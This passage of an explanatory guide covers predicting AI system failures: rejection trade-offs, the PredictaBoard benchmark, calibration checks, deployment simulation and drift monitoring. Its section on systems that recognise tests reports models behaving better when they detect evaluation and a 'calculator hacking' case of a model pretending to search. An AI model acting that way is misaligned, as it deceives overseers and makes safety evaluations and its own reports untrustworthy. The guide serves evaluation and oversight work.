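The charity can then weight approval differently for each topic, or leave it out for eviction, and check the new version on fresh answers. It shouldn't accept worse results on eviction just because the average improves, since a wrong answer about eviction can lead to someone losing their home.

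### Rejecting risky requests

People often use a predictor to decide which requests to keep away from the system. Suppose 800 of 1,000 requests would succeed, and the predictor rejects 150, of which 100 would have failed.

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 750 | 100 | 850 |
| Rejected | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Rejecting 150 requests with the predictor avoids half of the failures but also loses 50 of the 800 successes (6.25%). Accuracy on the accepted requests rises from 80% to 88.2% (750 of 850). Rejecting 150 requests at random would have left accuracy at about 80%.

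This trade-off is worthwhile if avoiding 100 failures matters more than losing 50 successes, leaving aside what it takes to handle the rejected requests some other way. That means a failure must do more than half as much harm as a success does good, which is easily true for medical doses but perhaps not for film recommendations.

The accepted requests still have an error rate of 11.8%, so the predictor has to reject more if the limit is 10%. Assuming that half of the next requests it rejects would have failed, rejecting another 38 brings the error rate just below 10% and leaves 812 accepted.

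### PredictaBoard

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) turned this trade-off into a benchmark that scores each language model together with a predictor of its success. If a model always fails, a predictor that always gives it a 0% chance of success gets a perfect Brier score of 0, so scoring predictors alone would reward useless systems. Scoring models alone would ignore whether anyone can tell when they will fail. In the paper's illustration, system A is right 66% of the time and its predictor has a Brier score of 0.132, while system B is right only 50% of the time but its predictor has a score of 0.029. Pair B does better because users can tell which half of the tasks to give it.

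To score a model and its predictor as a pair, Pacchiardi and colleagues reject tasks in order, starting with those that have the lowest predicted chance of success. The accuracy-rejection curve plots the model's accuracy on the remaining tasks against the share rejected. The main score is the largest share of tasks that the pair can accept while keeping errors within 5%, 10% or 20% of accepted tasks. In the example with 1,000 requests, the score at the 10% limit would be about 81%. At 20% it would be 100% even without a predictor, so the score at a generous limit mostly measures the model. The area under the curve summarises the results across all limits in one number.

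Predictors may use the model's internal activations but not its answers. The first version has results for 41 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 exam questions. The questions are split at random into training, validation and test sets. The baseline predictors work from the question's text. Each combines one of four ways of turning text into numbers with one of three classifiers, which gives 12 predictors per model, or 492 model-predictor pairs.

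Most of the predictors hardly beat guessing, and the best reached an AUC of about 0.7. Pacchiardi and colleagues also used Winkler's score, a rescaled Brier score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the model's average. This allows comparisons between strong and weak models. The best predictors scored about 0.15, and many scored below 0. Mild overconfidence is enough to produce a negative score. For a model with 80% accuracy, predicting a 90% chance of success scores 0.75 if the model succeeds and −4.25 if it fails.

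The best pairs accepted a good share of tasks at the 20% limit, but this is less impressive given that the strongest model was right 75% of the time. The share dropped sharply at 10% and was close to zero for every pair at limits below 5%. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the limit, so a builder has to choose the limit before choosing the pair.

The out-of-distribution test measured how well predictors trained on MMLU-Pro predicted results on 5,761 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They did worse than on MMLU-Pro, especially in calibration, and different pairs of model and predictor ranked highest. Some change in the ranking was inevitable, because the three GPT-4o models, including the most accurate model on MMLU-Pro, had no results on BIG-Bench Hard.

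Pacchiardi and colleagues also read the worst mistakes of the best pair at the 20% limit. The five failures that the predictor had rated most likely to be successes were on short questions, many of which looked easy. The five successes it had rated least likely were on very long questions, many about law or engineering. They attribute these surprises to the model rather than the predictor. But the same pattern would appear if the predictor had just learned that short questions are easy, and ten examples are too few to tell which explanation is right.

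The models in the benchmark date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The method still works for current systems, and it works for safety as well as correctness.

### Calibration in groups and at low probabilities

Like AUC, the accuracy-rejection curve depends only on the ranking, so a badly calibrated predictor can still do well on it. PredictaBoard also finds each cut-off from the test results, whereas a builder has to fix the cut-off in advance. Suppose a predictor trained on exam questions ranks tenants' questions well but overstates every chance of success by 20 points. A rule that accepts requests at 80% or more will then accept some that have only a 60% chance of success. The builder should choose the cut-off on validation data and then test that exact rule.

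Good overall calibration can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose that requests given an 80% chance of success do succeed 80% of the time, but the three quarters in English succeed 90% of the time and the rest, in Polish, only 50%. The prediction is right on average but far too optimistic for Polish speakers. Builders should therefore compare predicted and observed rates for each user group and type of task. They should collect more data before judging small groups, since 50 requests with a true success rate of 80% can easily show an observed rate anywhere from 69% to 91%.

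Low probabilities need a separate check because errors in them barely change the usual scores. If a predictor puts the chance of harm at 0.1% and the truth is 1%, its expected Brier score is worse by only 0.00008, but over 10,000 uses about 100 people would be harmed instead of the predicted 10. A chart with ten equal-width bins would put both probabilities in the lowest bin. It is better to compare the predicted and observed numbers of harms and state the error as a ratio, here a factor of 10. This takes a lot of data, as the rule of three implies.

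### Outcomes nobody sees

Rejected requests produce no outcomes. In the example with 1,000 requests, the logs would contain 850 requests, of which 88.2% succeeded. A manager who sees only the logs might conclude that the system has improved and relax the cut-off.

Retraining the predictor on these logs makes the problem worse. If it rejected all but the simplest questions about eviction, the chatbot will appear to do well on eviction in the logs, and the next version of the predictor will accept harder questions. Even the AUC becomes misleading, because it usually falls among accepted requests, where the failures that were easiest to predict are missing.

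The remedy is to test a random sample, as for tasks rejected on a forecast. For 30 of the 150 rejected requests, the charity could let an adviser answer the tenant while the chatbot drafts a reply that only the lawyer sees. Each result would then represent five requests, so if 20 of the 30 drafts were wrong, the charity would estimate 100 avoided failures. The 95% interval for the failure rate would be wide, from about 49% to 81%, but a larger sample would narrow it.

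### Systems that recognise a test

All these checks rely on the system behaving the same in tests as in use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) warns that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check for unwanted behaviour. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a predictor trained on the results will underestimate harm in real use. A random split of the test data can't reveal this error, because the error affects both parts equally.

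One answer is to build tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies becomes the forecast of the new model's rate. After release, the same grader measures the real rate.

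The simulated conversations were hard to tell from real ones. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of traditional evaluations as tests, mostly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of misbehaviour rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, but after changing their method, which they did after the model's release. Overall, the forecasts did not beat the simplest baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were closer than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average log-loss was no better.

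Both publications emphasise the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Simulation was closer to the actual rate than the "no change" baseline in 8 of them. That comparison favours simulation, because the baseline is by definition off by at least that factor in these categories, and nobody knows before a release which categories they will be. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, compared with 7 for OpenAI's set of deliberately challenging prompts.

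The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that without these differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

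Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites, and running an untested model on real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The team had another model imitate the tools' responses instead. When the imitating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code and examples of past responses, its imitations were good enough that a model asked to pick out the real run was right only about half the time.

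OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Outsiders don't have the private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with the private conversations.

The problem has become more pressing with newer models. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor. Apollo Research, which tested Astra independently, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also ran a deployment simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra triggered about half as many warnings of severe misalignment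 as GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo's objection also applies to this result to the extent that Astra took the simulation for a test.

For a predictor of harm, labels from replayed conversations are better than labels from obvious tests. The replayed tasks should also be as long as real ones. OpenAI made this point in July 2026 after incidents with a model that works for long periods. It also found that improving results on tests based on those incidents led to safer behaviour in real use.

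### Monitoring and retraining

A predictor that passes every test can still go out of date, because the provider may update the system and users may change what they ask once they learn what the system does well. Retesting the predictor only when a new version of the system is released is not enough. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more within one model's lifetime than between successive models, although changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this.

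The most useful routine check compares the number of successes with the sum of the predicted probabilities:

z = (observed successes − expected successes) / √(sum of p(1 − p))

If 500 accepted requests each had a predicted 88% chance of success, the charity should expect 440 successes, with a standard deviation of about 7.3. If only 415 succeed, z is −25 / 7.3, or about −3.4, which would rarely happen by chance. With weekly checks, z will pass 2 in either direction about twice a year even if nothing is wrong, so 3 is a more sensible alarm threshold.

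| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| The provider changes the model, its instructions or its tools | Run the reference instances again before relying on old predictions |
| Successes fall short of predictions, but the ranking still holds | Recalibrate |
| The AUC falls on a sample that includes rejected requests | Retrain on recent records |
| More requests are unlike anything in the training data | Have experts grade a sample of them, then retrain |
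| The average for each task type predicts just as well | Use the averages until a new predictor beats them |
| An incident reveals a new kind of harm | Add tests for it and predict it as a separate outcome |

Recalibration needs only a few hundred recent outcomes, while retraining may need thousands. Before switching to the new predictor, the builder can run both predictors on the same incoming requests for a few weeks, using only the old one for decisions. Once the experts' grades arrive, the builder can compare the two.
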